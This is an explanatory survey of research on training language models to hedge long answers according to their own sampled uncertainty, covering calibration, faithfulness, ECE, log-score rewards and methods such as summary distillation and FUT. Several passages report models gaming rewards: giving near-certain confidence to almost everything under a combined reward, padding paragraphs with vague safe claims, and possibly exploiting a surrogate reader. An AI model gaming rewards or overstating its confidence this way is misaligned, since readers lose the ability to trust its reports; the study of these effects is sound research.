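# Training language models to hedge long answers from their own sampled uncertainty

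## Claims, sampled answers and what a hedge should report

A large language model writes an answer one word or word fragment at a time. It picks each one at random, according to probabilities it computes from the text so far, so the same question can get different answers. If a user asks about the life of a little-known engineer, one answer might say she was born in Ghent and another that she was born in Bruges, usually with either birthplace presented as settled fact.

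Since 2024, several research groups have tried to fix this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. They measure how uncertain the model is about each part of a long answer, rewrite the answer so that its wording matches that uncertainty, and train the model to write that way on its own.

### Why one number does not fit a long answer

A single probability is enough for a one-word answer, which is either right or wrong, but it is ambiguous for a long answer, which can be partly right. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, point out that "80% confident" could mean either an 80% chance that the whole answer is correct or certainty that 80% of it is correct. If each of twenty statements in a biography has a 95% chance of being true, and errors are independent, the expected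 share of true statements is 95%, but the chance that all twenty are true is about 36% (0.95²⁰). A reader given only the 36% figure may discard a good biography, while one given only the 95% figure may trust every statement in it.

Huang and colleagues replace the single value with a distribution of confidence over levels of correctness, such as half right and fully right. This removes the ambiguity, but the distribution still describes the answer as a whole, so it doesn't help a reader decide whether to check the birthplace or the employer.

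The fine-tuning methods therefore work on claims. A claim is one checkable statement taken from a longer answer (some papers write "atomic claim" or "assertion"), so the sentence "She was born in Ghent and worked for the Corvin Bridge Company" contains two claims. Researchers commonly measure a claim by sample agreement or by a fact-checker verdict. Sample agreement is the share of independently sampled answers that support the claim, or do not contradict it. A fact-checker verdict is a label, supported or refuted, based on comparing the claim with an outside source such as an encyclopedia. Some methods instead ask the model to score its own claims. A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that a method attaches to a claim before turning that number into words.

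A hedge is wording that shows the reader how sure the model is, such as "possibly", "I am not sure when" or "with 60% confidence". The training target is the rewritten answer, including its hedges, that the model learns to produce.

Sample agreement can be measured by counting the samples that don't contradict a claim or the samples that support it, and the choice matters for long answers. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) counts contradictions. For the claim that Barack Obama was born in 1961, the sampled answer "August 4, 1961" agrees and "Probably 1955" contradicts. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model to judge whether each sample supports the claim. The two methods give nearly the same score for one-line answers, because every answer addresses the same question, but their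 scores can differ widely for biographies. If one of ten sampled biographies mentions a prize and the other nine never mention it, the prize scores 1.0 when counting contradictions and 0.1 when counting support. Counting contradictions can therefore make a detail invented in a single sample look certain. Counting support gives a low score to a true but minor detail that most samples leave out for lack of room.

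### From samples to a trained model

The methods differ in their parts but share an order of work.

1. Put each training question to the model several times and keep all the answers.
2. Split an answer into claims, usually with the help of another language model.
3. Score each claim by sample agreement, by the model's own rating or by a fact-checker.
4. Keep the strong claims as they stand, and hedge or drop the weak ones.
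5. Reassemble the claims into readable text, which becomes the training target.
6. Fine-tune the model on many pairs of question and target.

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) follow this order closely in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, sampling ten answers for each of 5,654 training questions. They skip the second step in practice because at least 98% of their short answers contained a single claim.

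Confidence scores separate true answers from false ones only roughly, so dropping every doubtful claim at the fourth step, though simpler than hedging, would also remove true claims. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) simulated a model that was wrong on 25% of its answers, with confidence scores about as discriminating as those in published tests. Withholding low-scoring answers until the error rate fell to 5% also removed 52% of the correct ones. Hedging keeps those correct answers but marks them as uncertain.

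Two techniques are standard for the sixth step. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce a given target by raising the probability of each next word in it. It uses no examples of answers to avoid. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same question and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. For example, a biography that hedges a doubtful employer might be preferred to one that states the employer as fact, which trains the model directly on where to hedge. Eikema and colleagues use SFT alone, while *LoGU* (2024), which gets its targets from a fact-checker, applies SFT and then DPO.

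One could skip the training and run the first five steps each time a user asks a question. For a biography with fifteen claims, checked against nine other samples, that means generating ten biographies, making 135 comparisons and making further calls for splitting and rewriting. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) rates the computation needed to run sampling-based scores as medium or high, compared with low to medium for asking the model how confident it is. Eikema and colleagues judge the full procedure too computationally demanding for interactive use, so they run it in advance to create training data. Generating the data takes 15 hours and fine-tuning each model takes about 2.5 hours on one graphics processor. The fine-tuned model then produces a hedged answer in a single pass.

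The trained model must place its hedges without access to the other nine biographies, so it has to have learned some internal signal of how much they would have varied. The targets can also become outdated, because a training set is fixed while the right hedge depends on the model's knowledge at the time (Yona et al., 2026). If a target expresses doubt about a fact the model reliably recalls, it trains the model to express uncertainty it doesn't have.

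### Ten biographies of an engineer

Take an invented bridge engineer, Ilse Marant, and ten sampled biographies of her. Nine give Ghent as her birthplace and one gives Bruges. Five name the Corvin Bridge Company as her employer, and the other five name various other firms. One mentions that she won the Aldous Medal, about which the rest are silent. Counted by support, the three claims score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Suppose the researcher keeps claims at 0.8 or above, hedges those between 0.3 and 0.8 and drops the rest. The training target then reads:

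> Ilse Marant was a bridge engineer, born in Ghent. She possibly worked for the Corvin Bridge Company, but I am not sure who employed her.

Other cut-offs are possible. Eikema and colleagues use nine levels, where a score of 0.9 gets a "very likely" and only higher scores count as certain. Ten samples also give only a rough estimate. If the model would name Ghent in 70% of all the biographies it could write, nine or more of the ten samples would name it about 15% of the time, and the target would then overstate how consistently the model names Ghent. Liu and colleagues draw 20 samples, citing earlier work that found little improvement in the estimate beyond that number.

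Now suppose that Marant was in fact born in Bruges, that she did work for Corvin and that the medal is an invention. Sample agreement knows nothing of this, and the target above stays as it is. A fact-checker with a good source refutes the birthplace and supports the employer, which produces a different target:

> Ilse Marant was a bridge engineer. I am not sure where she was born. She worked for the Corvin Bridge Company.

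| Claim | Biographies that agree | True? | Target from sample agreement | Target from a fact-checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Ghent | 9 of 10 | No | Stated plainly | Hedged |
| Worked for Corvin | 5 of 10 | Yes | Hedged | Stated plainly |
| Won the Aldous Medal | 1 of 10 | No | Dropped | Hedged or dropped |

The two methods disagree on the first two claims. The fact-checker's target would have the model express doubt about a birthplace that it gives nine times in ten, and assert an employer that it gives only half the time.

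### Calibration and faithfulness

The two targets are based on different standards, calibration and faithfulness. Calibration means that stated confidence matches how often the claims are true. In Wang and Zhang's illustration, about 80% of the answers given with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Faithfulness means that stated confidence matches how much the model's own samples agree, whether or not the claim is true.

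The plain statement "Born in Ghent" is close to faithful, because its wording conveys near certainty and the agreement is 0.9. But it is false, and a model that makes many such statements is badly calibrated. "I am not sure where she was born" helps calibration but is unfaithful, because the model's answers hardly vary. Yona, Geva and Matias call errors like "Born in Ghent" "honest mistakes" and hold that only better knowledge can remove them. In their view, a model can in principle learn to report its own variability because it already contains the information it needs, but it may contain no sign that Ghent is wrong.

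They also raise the objection that models may encode more about truth than present techniques can extract. Much of the case for fact-checker targets depends on that possibility. If some internal trace distinguishes the false birthplace from the true employer, training on the fact-checker's verdicts can teach the model to use it. If there is no such trace, the model can at best learn a rule about kinds of claim, for instance that birthplaces of obscure engineers are often wrong. Such a rule could still improve calibration, though it would contain no information specific to Marant.

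Calibration is a property of many claims taken together, and no single sentence about Marant can be calibrated or uncalibrated by itself. Researchers usually summarize it as expected calibration error (ECE): group the claims by stated confidence, take the gap between average stated confidence and the share of true claims in each group, and average the gaps, with larger groups counting for more. In symbols,

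ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |confidence_g − accuracy_g|,

where n_g is the number of claims in group g and N the number in all. Suppose a model states 100 claims at 80% and 60 of them are true. The gap is 20 percentage points, and if those are all the claims there are, the ECE is 20 points. Add 300 claims stated at 60%, of which 165, or 55%, are true. That group's gap is 5 points, and the ECE becomes (100 × 20 + 300 × 5) / 400, or 8.75 points. The bars in the formula discard the sign, so too much doubt counts as heavily as too little.

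A model can have a low ECE and still produce useless hedges. Yona, Geva and Matias describe a model that assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its ECE is zero, but its hedges don't help readers tell good answers from bad ones. Measuring faithfulness would reveal this problem wherever sample agreement varied from answer to answer. Where sample agreement matches how often answers are true, faithful hedges are also calibrated, so the choice between the two standards matters less.

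### How models word their answers without such training

The need for training rests on a 2024 finding by Yona and colleagues, who tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Gemini on two sets of factual questions with short answers. PopQA has many questions about obscure people and works, and Natural Questions contains queries that real users typed. For each answer, they drew 20 more samples and had Gemini Ultra, the largest Gemini model, count how many contradicted it. Gemini Ultra also rated the answer's decisiveness, the probability a reader would give the claim from its wording alone. Combining the two measures gives a score of 1 for perfect faithfulness and about 0.5 for a model that always sounds certain.

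With an ordinary prompt, the models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 and produced no hedges, even though the most consistent model had an average sample agreement of only about 0.8 on PopQA. Instructing the models to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, but most of the others stayed below 0.60. The hedges that appeared were only weakly related to which answers varied.

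Liu and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2025 with 16 models and ten datasets, including mathematics and science as well as general knowledge. Without any instruction about uncertainty, scores averaged over the datasets ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and decisiveness stayed near its maximum even where the samples disagreed widely. Choosing the best of several simple prompts for each dataset raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62.

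In the same experiments, GPT-4o-mini's faithfulness score on PopQA fell from 0.57 to 0.21 under a prompting technique meant to improve calibration, in which the model lists facts and reflects on them before giving its confidence. Liu and colleagues also compared faithfulness with the ECE of sample agreement, which measures how closely agreement matched accuracy. Across datasets, the correlation was weak for nine of the 16 models, and for several of the others, more faithful wording went with worse calibration.

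The evidence for newer models is less direct. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, told 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to hedge when uncertain. They then computed the average sample agreement for each hedge phrase, so a model could use "perhaps" in its own sense and still pass if it used the word consistently. These averages barely differed between phrases. Within a dataset, their standard deviation was about 16% of their mean for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, counting unhedged sentences as one more kind of wording. The phrases' meanings also shifted between subjects. Using the averages from one dataset to predict the agreement behind GPT-5's phrases gave a mean error of 0.11 on that dataset and 0.26 on others. The study tests whether hedge words carry information when a prompt asks for them, but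 not how decisive the same models sound without that prompt.

Models trained to reason at length before answering do write more doubtfully, but the doubt is poorly placed. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, with a version fine-tuned on reasoning traces. On graduate-level science questions its decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while a confidence estimate drawn from its internal activations rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89. The training had added hesitation and self-correction to the text without any matching loss of internal confidence. (Gani and colleagues score whole reasoning steps on a modified scale, so their faithfulness figures do not line up with the earlier ones.)

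Apart from the work on reasoning traces, these measurements come mostly from short answers. Yona, Aharoni and Geva scored one claim per answer, and Liu and colleagues cut off every output at 250 tokens, a little under 200 English words. *UNCLE* (2025) is a benchmark for long answers, where true and false claims appear together.

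## Summarising many samples into one hedged paragraph

One way to hedge a paragraph is to have a second language model merge several sampled paragraphs, noting how often each claim appeared. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* to build training targets for Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta. They then added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes paragraphs and training makes the high-reward ones more likely.

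### From eight paragraphs to one training target

The questions come from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions with short known answers. Trivia questions normally get one-line answers, so Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, first rewrites each question as a request for a paragraph. For example, a question about the book in which a boy hides in an apple barrel becomes a request for a paragraph about that book. The request does not include the answer, *Treasure Island*.

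Llama 2 7B in its raw form continues text and doesn't reliably follow requests, so the prompt begins with eight sample requests, each followed by a paragraph that GPT-4 wrote and the researchers checked against Wikipedia. Llama then writes eight paragraphs for each new request. Claude 2 reads all eight and is instructed to write one consensus paragraph, with its confidence in each claim matching how often the claim appears. If six paragraphs name *Treasure Island* and two name *Kidnapped*, the summary should give the first about 75% confidence and the second about 25%. The hedges include both numbers and phrases such as "I am fairly sure".

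Band and colleagues produced summaries for 10,000 requests and used SFT to train Llama to write the summary directly from the request. They call this summary distillation, because the model learns to produce in one pass what had taken eight samples and a merging step. In the merging step, Claude splits, scores, hedges and reassembles the claims in one go. This is simple, and the summary can present rival answers side by side, which is awkward for methods that score each claim separately. However, it produces no table of confidence scores to check against the samples.

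### Calibration measured through a reader

"I am fairly sure" has no numerical value until somebody reads it and decides how much to rely on it. Band and colleagues therefore define calibration through the reader. A person reads a paragraph, later meets a question that it bears on, and forms a forecast, which is a set of probabilities over the possible answers. The model is calibrated for that reader if those forecasts are calibrated. In the version that the experiments measure, the condition concerns only the answer the reader thinks most likely:

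P(top answer is correct | reader gives it probability β) = β, for every β between 0 and 1.

A stricter version applies to the whole forecast. Among all forecasts that give 60% to one answer, 30% to a second and 10% to a third, the first answer should be correct 60% of the time, the second 30% and the third 10%.

This avoids the problem that a single probability can't describe the uncertainty in a long answer. A paragraph can support a separate forecast for each question asked about it, and researchers can check the probability given in each forecast.

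The definition also connects hedging to decisions. Suppose the reader loses 1 point for a wrong answer, 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and nothing for a right answer. The reader should then answer whenever the paragraph supports a confidence above 70%. At 90% confidence, the reader expects to lose an average of 0.1 points per question, and this is correct if such answers are right 90% of the time. If they are right only 60% of the time, the reader loses an average of 0.4 points, more than by saying "I don't know" every time. Using earlier results in decision theory, Band and colleagues prove that a reader with calibrated forecasts can predict the average loss in decisions of this kind, and that no other cut-off would give that reader a lower average loss.

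A model calibrated for one reader may be miscalibrated for another who takes "likely" to mean something else. The definition of calibration also depends on which questions readers ask, so it doesn't cover claims that no question touches. It doesn't include agreement between samples either, so the two training stages use different standards. The summary stage trains for faithfulness, meaning that the stated percentages should track the model's own samples, while reinforcement learning trains for calibration by rewarding forecasts that match the known answers.

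### Why the log score punishes overclaiming

A human could not read every paragraph during training, and calling Claude for each one would be expensive. Band and colleagues instead had Claude read paragraphs for 20,000 questions, then trained two smaller models to imitate its forecasts and act together as a surrogate reader. One model lists every answer a paragraph offers to the question, and the other assigns each answer a probability.

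For each of another 40,000 questions, the distilled Llama writes a paragraph, the surrogate reader makes its forecast, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gives the known answer. A separate penalty keeps the model close to its distilled version, which makes it harder for the model to exploit the surrogate's mistakes.

The table gives the reward for different stated confidences on questions with two possible answers, where the model's favored answer is right 60% of the time. The rest of the stated probability goes to the other answer. The reward treats any probability below 0.01% as 0.01%, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

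| Confidence in the favored answer | Reward when right | Reward when wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 60% | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.67 |
| 80% | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.78 |
| 95% | −0.05 | −3.00 | −1.23 |
| 100% | 0 | −9.21 | −3.68 |

Stating 95% instead of 60% gains 0.46 points each time the answer is right and loses 2.08 each time it is wrong. If the model is right 60% of the time, the losses outweigh the gains, and stating 60% gives the best average score. A simpler reward, equal to the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, would average 0.52 for stating 60% and 0.60 for claiming certainty, so it would train the model to overstate its confidence. The log score is strictly proper, meaning that only the true probabilities give the highest average score.

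The honest 60% scores well only if the paragraph also names the other answer. The surrogate reader assigns zero probability to any answer the paragraph doesn't mention, and the full reward subtracts five times the gap between 1 and the sum of the listed probabilities. If the paragraph gives only Ghent, at 60%, and the surrogate reads it literally, the average reward is about −6.0: −0.3 from the cases where Ghent is right, −3.7 from those where it is wrong, and −2 for the missing 40%. That is worse than stating Ghent as plain fact. Adding "or Bruges, with 40%" brings the average back to −0.67.

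The trained model's paragraph on the apple barrel gives *Treasure Island* 75%, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15%, *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* 5% and some other book 5%, for a total of 100%.

### Results on TriviaQA

Band and colleagues tested the models on 11,313 questions not used in training, using Claude to simulate a reader. For about a thousand of these questions, paid human readers also made forecasts based on paragraphs from three of the models. The researchers told both Claude and the human readers to ignore what they already knew and rely on the paragraph.

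For comparison, the researchers trained Llama on single paragraphs without hedges and then trained that model further with a reward for correct answers. These factuality-trained models learned from the same sets of questions as the hedging models.

| Model | Accuracy, simulated reader | ECE, simulated reader | Accuracy, human readers | ECE, human readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain paragraphs, SFT | 61.2% | 0.388 | – | – |
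| Plain paragraphs, SFT and a reward for correctness | 63.3% | 0.367 | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| Eight example summaries in the prompt, no training | 61.4% | 0.257 | – | – |
| Summary distillation | 61.0% | 0.166 | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| Summary distillation and log-score reward | 64.7% | 0.108 | 60.1% | 0.116 |
| Eight samples summarized at answer time | 63.7% | 0.112 | – | – |

The fall in ECE from 0.367 to 0.108 looks larger than it should because, for the simulated test, Band and colleagues set the confidence of every unhedged answer to 1. The ECE of the factuality-trained models is therefore their error rate, and 0.367 means that the model never hedged and got about 37% of the questions wrong. Any sensible hedging would lower that ECE, as would saying "63% sure" on every answer.

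Comparisons among the hedging models are more informative. The untrained model has an ECE of 0.257 when shown eight example summaries. Distillation lowers this to 0.166, and the log-score stage lowers it to 0.108. Plots of accuracy against stated confidence show that the trained models use a wide range of confidences and that accuracy rises with confidence, so the models are not hedging everything equally. The tables do not include a separate measure of how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

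The log-score stage also raised accuracy, by 3.8 points, while the correctness reward raised the plain model's accuracy by 2.2. This fits the reward, which increases when the model moves probability onto the true answer as well as when it states that probability honestly. With human readers, however, the two final models were about equally accurate (95% confidence intervals of 57.1–63.2% for the hedging model and 56.7–62.6% for the plain one).

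ECEs measured with human readers were close to those measured with Claude, which is the best evidence that training did more than fit the model to its surrogate reader. Humans and Claude agreed less on individual paragraphs. The correlation between their confidences was about 0.63 for the final model, compared with 0.99 for the plain model, where nearly every confidence is 1.

The panel was also selected partly for its agreement with Claude. Of 117 workers, 32 passed a first test, and the best 15 in a second test went on to the main task. The researchers then removed five workers whose agreement with Claude had dropped sharply and discarded their labels. This may have removed careless workers, but it also favored people who read hedges as Claude does. Because Claude had already written the summaries, taught the surrogate reader and guided the choice of the final version of the model, a panel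 chosen without reference to Claude would have provided a stronger test.

### What distillation loses and the reward restores

The last row of the table is an oracle, a comparison that uses resources the trained model does not have when it answers. For each test question, Llama writes eight paragraphs and Claude merges them into one. The distilled model is trained to imitate the merged paragraph without seeing any samples.

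The distilled model is less accurate than the summaries (61.0% against 63.7%) and has a higher ECE (0.166 against 0.112). The summaries probably owe part of their higher accuracy to voting, since the most common answer among eight paragraphs should be right more often than the answer in any one of them. Single paragraphs from the prompted model were right 61.9% of the time. Distillation transfers the summaries' style and some of their information about which answers are uncertain, but on these figures it doesn't transfer the accuracy gained by voting.

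After the log-score stage, the model matches the oracle, with 64.7% accuracy, an ECE of 0.108, and overlapping confidence intervals on both metrics. The model generates one paragraph per question, while the oracle requires eight paragraphs and a call to a stronger model.

The reward stage uses 40,000 known answers, which the oracle isn't given, so a model could earn a better score by learning which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, even if its samples on those questions all agree. After this training, the model may not be predicting its own eight samples, and "75%" need no longer mean that six of them would give the answer. Band and colleagues did not compare the trained model's stated confidence with the agreement among fresh samples, so the results don't show how much of the original faithfulness remains. The final model's ECE is two to three times as high on science and biomedical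 questions as on trivia.

A larger model needs less training to reach this level of calibration. With eight example summaries in its prompt and no fine-tuning, GPT-4 reached an ECE of 0.119 on a sample of 1,000 TriviaQA questions, compared with 0.220 when it wrote a paragraph directly. With the same kind of prompt, Llama's ECE was still 0.257.

### The summarizer's counts

The first stage depends on Claude counting claims correctly across eight paragraphs, and Band and colleagues report no test of whether it did. The low ECE of the summaries doesn't show that it did, because ECE compares stated confidence with the truth, not with the samples. If all eight samples agree but Claude writes "90%", and such answers are right 90% of the time, the miscount improves calibration while making the summary less faithful to the samples.

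A single training target based on only eight samples can be very inaccurate, but these random errors largely cancel out over 10,000 examples. Two kinds of systematic error seem likely, and these would not cancel out.

The method leaves Claude to decide whether a paragraph that omits a claim counts as evidence against it, and Claude may not decide the same way each time. Claude can also answer many of the questions itself. If three of eight paragraphs name *Treasure Island* and the rest are split among other books, Claude may recognize the story and give that title more than three-eighths of the weight. The training target would then express more confidence than Llama's samples support. The summaries were right 1.8 points more often than single paragraphs, a gain that could come from voting across the samples or from Claude's own knowledge. It would be easy to check this directly on a few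 hundred TriviaQA questions by using a program to count how many of the eight paragraphs give each answer and comparing the counts with the percentages in the summary.

### Accuracy gained by saying less

A writer can also avoid error by being vague. "Ilse Marant was born in Flanders" is true whether she was born in Ghent or Bruges, and a score that counts true claims gives it the same credit as naming the correct city. The TriviaQA test partly guards against this, since the reader's top answer has to match the known one. A paragraph that offers no answer counts as wrong and fully confident.

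The guard covers only the one claim that answers the question. The reward does not directly score the other sentences, and in the published examples many of them contain little information. Asked about tanagers, the factuality-trained model describes their habitats, flocks and calls. The hedging model writes that it is unsure of their range and habitat, then ends by saying it is certain that they are colorful songbirds native to the Americas. The paragraph on the apple barrel ends by expressing certainty that generations of readers have loved the book. Such sentences are unlikely to be wrong, and they surround the one useful hedge with confident statements that few readers would need to check.

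Band and colleagues noticed the effect when they scored every claim in generated biographies. To their surprise, the distilled model was more accurate than the plain model trained with a reward for correctness, which they attribute to a larger share of true but less precise claims. A fair comparison would therefore also need to count the specific true facts each model gives. On TriviaQA, the model could stay as accurate on the tested answer while the rest of the paragraph became less informative, and neither column of the table would show this.

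### Rewards on sentence and claim scores

Two later projects attach a number to each sentence or claim instead of writing hedges into the prose. Both compare reward-based training with SFT on corrected answers alone.

*LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains models to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. The training targets are the model's own sentences with scores from a fact-checker. After SFT on these, one version continues with DPO on pairs of answers, where the worse answer has the same sentences but random wrong scores. Another continues with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and favors those with above-average rewards. The main reward for this version is again a log score. Each sentence is judged only by how true it is, so a score of 8 already implies a 20% chance of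 error, and the model doesn't need to name rival answers.

The researchers tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions about entities that chatbot users had asked about. The SFT model had an average calibration error of 15.1 percentage points, measured with a variant of ECE that allows for partly true sentences. DPO reduced this to 5.4 and GRPO to 8.2. The rank correlation between scores and truth rose much less, from 0.59 to 0.62 with DPO and 0.63 with GRPO. SFT had already taught the model roughly which sentences to doubt, and the further training mainly corrected how high or low the scores were.

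Zhang and colleagues suggest that SFT treats the scores as unrelated words, so when the target is 9, an 8 counts as just as wrong as a 0. For one true sentence they examined, the GRPO model ranked the possible scores 10, 9, 8, 7 and so on, while the SFT model ranked them 10, 0, 1, 4. But when they used a loss for SFT that depends on numerical distance, the calibration error grew from 15.2 to 19.8 points on a test with fixed text, so a lack of ordering can't be the whole explanation.

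The comparison may also be uneven. The paper describes giving the SFT model a second round of training to match the others, but that model's reported results are identical to those of the model GRPO training started from. The researchers excluded Band and colleagues' method because they considered worded hedges unsuitable for automatic scoring, so there is no direct comparison between that method and their own.

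In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) present CURE, a method that has the model list its claims and give each a confidence between 0 and 1. They start with SFT on about 3,000 answers whose confidences they corrected after a fact-check. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to keep its claims relevant and checkable, and DPO trains the confidences. The last stage rewards true claims but leaves the confidence tokens out of the update.

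With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on FactBench, a set of questions chosen because they tend to draw false answers, ECE barely changed, from 0.137 after SFT to 0.136 after the full procedure. However, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim received higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one rose from 56% to 67% (ties count as half, and random ordering would give 50%). On biographies both measures improved. ECE fell from 0.361 to 0.189 and the share of pairs ranked correctly rose from 62% to 68%, though many false claims still received higher confidence than true ones.

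Liu and Wang also tried a single reward for both true claims and accurate confidence. The model became more accurate, but about 95% of its confidences were above 0.9. As true claims came to outnumber false ones, the model could easily score well by giving high confidence to everything. The log score of Band and colleagues also rewards both truth and honest confidence, but without making the model highly confident in nearly everything. One likely reason is that their question is fixed before the model writes, so the model can't raise its reward by choosing easier claims.

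The choice of training algorithm may also matter. GRPO compares whole answers that contain different claims, so differences in how many claims are true can outweigh differences in confidence. The DPO pairs keep the claims nearly the same and vary the confidence. When Liu and Wang trained confidence separately, DPO reached 65% on the sorting measure and GRPO 60%. Zhang and colleagues found no such gap when the model scored sentences in its own answers, so DPO's advantage may be specific to the claim-by-claim format.

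## Choosing hedge words by how often samples contradict a claim

Band and colleagues' reward stage changes both a model's answers and how it hedges them. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), which Eikema and colleagues published in October 2025, is meant to change only the hedges. The fine-tuned model should give the same answers as before, in the same proportions, and add a hedge word that reflects how often its own samples contradict the answer.

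A hedge chosen this way describes the model's behavior. For Yona, Geva and Matias, a confident answer is one the model would probably repeat if asked again, and a doubtful answer is one it might contradict. If all the samples share an error, the method therefore marks that error as "certain".

### Counting contradictions

For a claim a in an answer to question x, the confidence score is one minus the expected contradiction rate:

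C(a) = 1 − E[a ⊥ Y | x].

Y is an answer the model might give to x, and a ⊥ Y equals 1 if Y contradicts a and 0 if it doesn't. E is the average over all such answers, weighted by their probability.

Eikema and colleagues estimate this average from ten answers per training question. They sample with the model's own probabilities, because always taking the most probable next word would hide the variation they want to measure. They treat each answer in turn as the one to hedge, and a smaller model that detects contradictions compares it with the other nine. This is a leave-one-out estimate. Including the answer itself would raise its score, because an answer never contradicts itself. An answer that all nine others contradict would score 0.1 instead of 0.

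### From a score to a hedge word

A nine-step table converts the score into a hedge word. Its cut-offs draw on a review by Vogel and colleagues of studies that asked people what probabilities they attach to hedging phrases. Nine comparisons can produce only ten scores, so the last column lists the counts that lead to each word.

| Confidence score | Hedge word | Contradictions among the nine other samples |
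|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.10 | Impossible | 9 |
| above 0.10 to 0.20 | Almost impossible | 8 |
| above 0.20 to 0.30 | Unlikely | 7 |
| above 0.30 to 0.40 | Somewhat doubtful | 6 |
| above 0.40 to 0.55 | Possible | 5 |
| above 0.55 to 0.70 | Likely | 3 or 4 |
| above 0.70 to 0.80 | Quite likely | 2 |
| above 0.80 to 0.90 | Very likely | 1 |
| above 0.90 to 1.00 | Certain | 0 |

Suppose the question is who employed Ilse Marant, the invented bridge engineer. Six of the ten sampled answers name the Corvin Bridge Company, and the other four each name a different firm. Four of the other nine samples contradict each Corvin answer and five do not, so the score is 5/9, or 0.56, and the hedge word is "likely". If only five answers had named Corvin, five of the other nine would contradict each of them, so the score would be 4/9, or 0.44, and the hedge word would be "possible".

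There are two ways to insert the hedge. In the interwoven version, a second language model rewrites the answer as "It is likely that Ilse Marant worked for the Corvin Bridge Company." In the appended version, a fixed sentence follows the original answer, as in "Ilse Marant worked for the Corvin Bridge Company. It is likely." Appending takes almost no extra computation and leaves the original wording intact. Interweaving reads more naturally but needs an extra model call for every answer.

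The low end of the table produces odd English. Each of the four answers that name another firm scores 0, so its training target begins "It is impossible that Ilse Marant worked for". The score shows only that none of the nine other samples was compatible with that answer. One of the four firms may be the right one, but a reader would take the sentence as a denial.

After interwoven training, OLMo2 13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used "impossible" or "almost impossible" in 54% of its answers to test questions from PopQA. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied that the director was unlikely to have been Bryan Elsley and named no one more likely. Eikema and colleagues have to tell GPT-5 to strip out the hedges before it compares answers in their tests, because a judge can mistake "almost impossible" for a contradiction. Human readers could easily make the same mistake.

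### Noise in the score

If the model's answers contradict a claim half the time, a score from nine comparisons has a standard error, or typical distance from the true value, of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 9), which is about 0.17. The steps in the table are 0.10 to 0.15 wide, so sampling noise alone can change the hedge word.

A claim with a true score of 0.5 should get "possible", but it gets that word only when exactly five of the nine samples contradict it, which happens 25% of the time. It gets "likely" 41% of the time, a stronger word 9% of the time, and "somewhat doubtful" or a weaker word the remaining 25%.

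Training on thousands of examples averages out some of this noise, but equally uncertain claims still come with different hedge words, so the model can at best learn the mixture of words. If it then always output the most probable word, it would use "likely" for the claim with a true score of 0.5, because two of the ten possible counts lead to "likely" and only one leads to "possible". A hundred comparisons per claim would reduce the standard error to 0.05 but require about ten times as many samples.

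### Why every sample gets a hedge

For Marant, FUT hedges all ten answers, six naming the Corvin Bridge Company and four naming other firms, so training does not push the model to favor one firm more than it already did. Hedging only the most common answer to each question would be simpler, but every training target for Marant would then read "It is likely that she worked for the Corvin Bridge Company." Training would push the model towards naming Corvin every time, and "likely" would become too weak for an answer the model always gives.

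Let f be the procedure that adds a hedge to an answer y, and let n(y) be what y asserts, ignoring its wording and any hedge. If hedging never changes the assertion, then n(f(y)) = n(y) for every y. Hedged and unhedged answers therefore name each firm equally often when y is drawn from the original model. The distribution of f(y) is called the pushforward of the original distribution under f.

The proof covers the training targets. It extends to the trained model only if fine-tuning reproduces those targets well and the training set keeps the answers in their original proportions. The second condition may not hold, because Eikema and colleagues balanced their training data by stratifying it across ten confidence bins. If they did this by taking similar numbers of examples from each bin, answers to the same question could enter the training set at different rates. For example, if the crowded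 lowest bin lost half its examples and the bin containing Corvin lost none, Corvin's share of the targets for that question would rise from 60% to 75%.

To measure any shift, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each PopQA question from the original OLMo2 13B and 20 from a fine-tuned version. A language model grouped the 40 answers by meaning. They then computed the total variation distance between the two sets, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in each group's share. If the original model named Corvin in 12 of 20 answers and the fine-tuned model in 10, and all the other answers named the same rival firm, the distance would be 0.10.

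Two sets of answers from the same model also differ by chance, so Eikema and colleagues used the distance between two such sets as a baseline. In their plots, the fine-tuned models stay close to this baseline, and the differences from it center near zero. Appending hedges changed the answers less than prompting the original model to hedge did.

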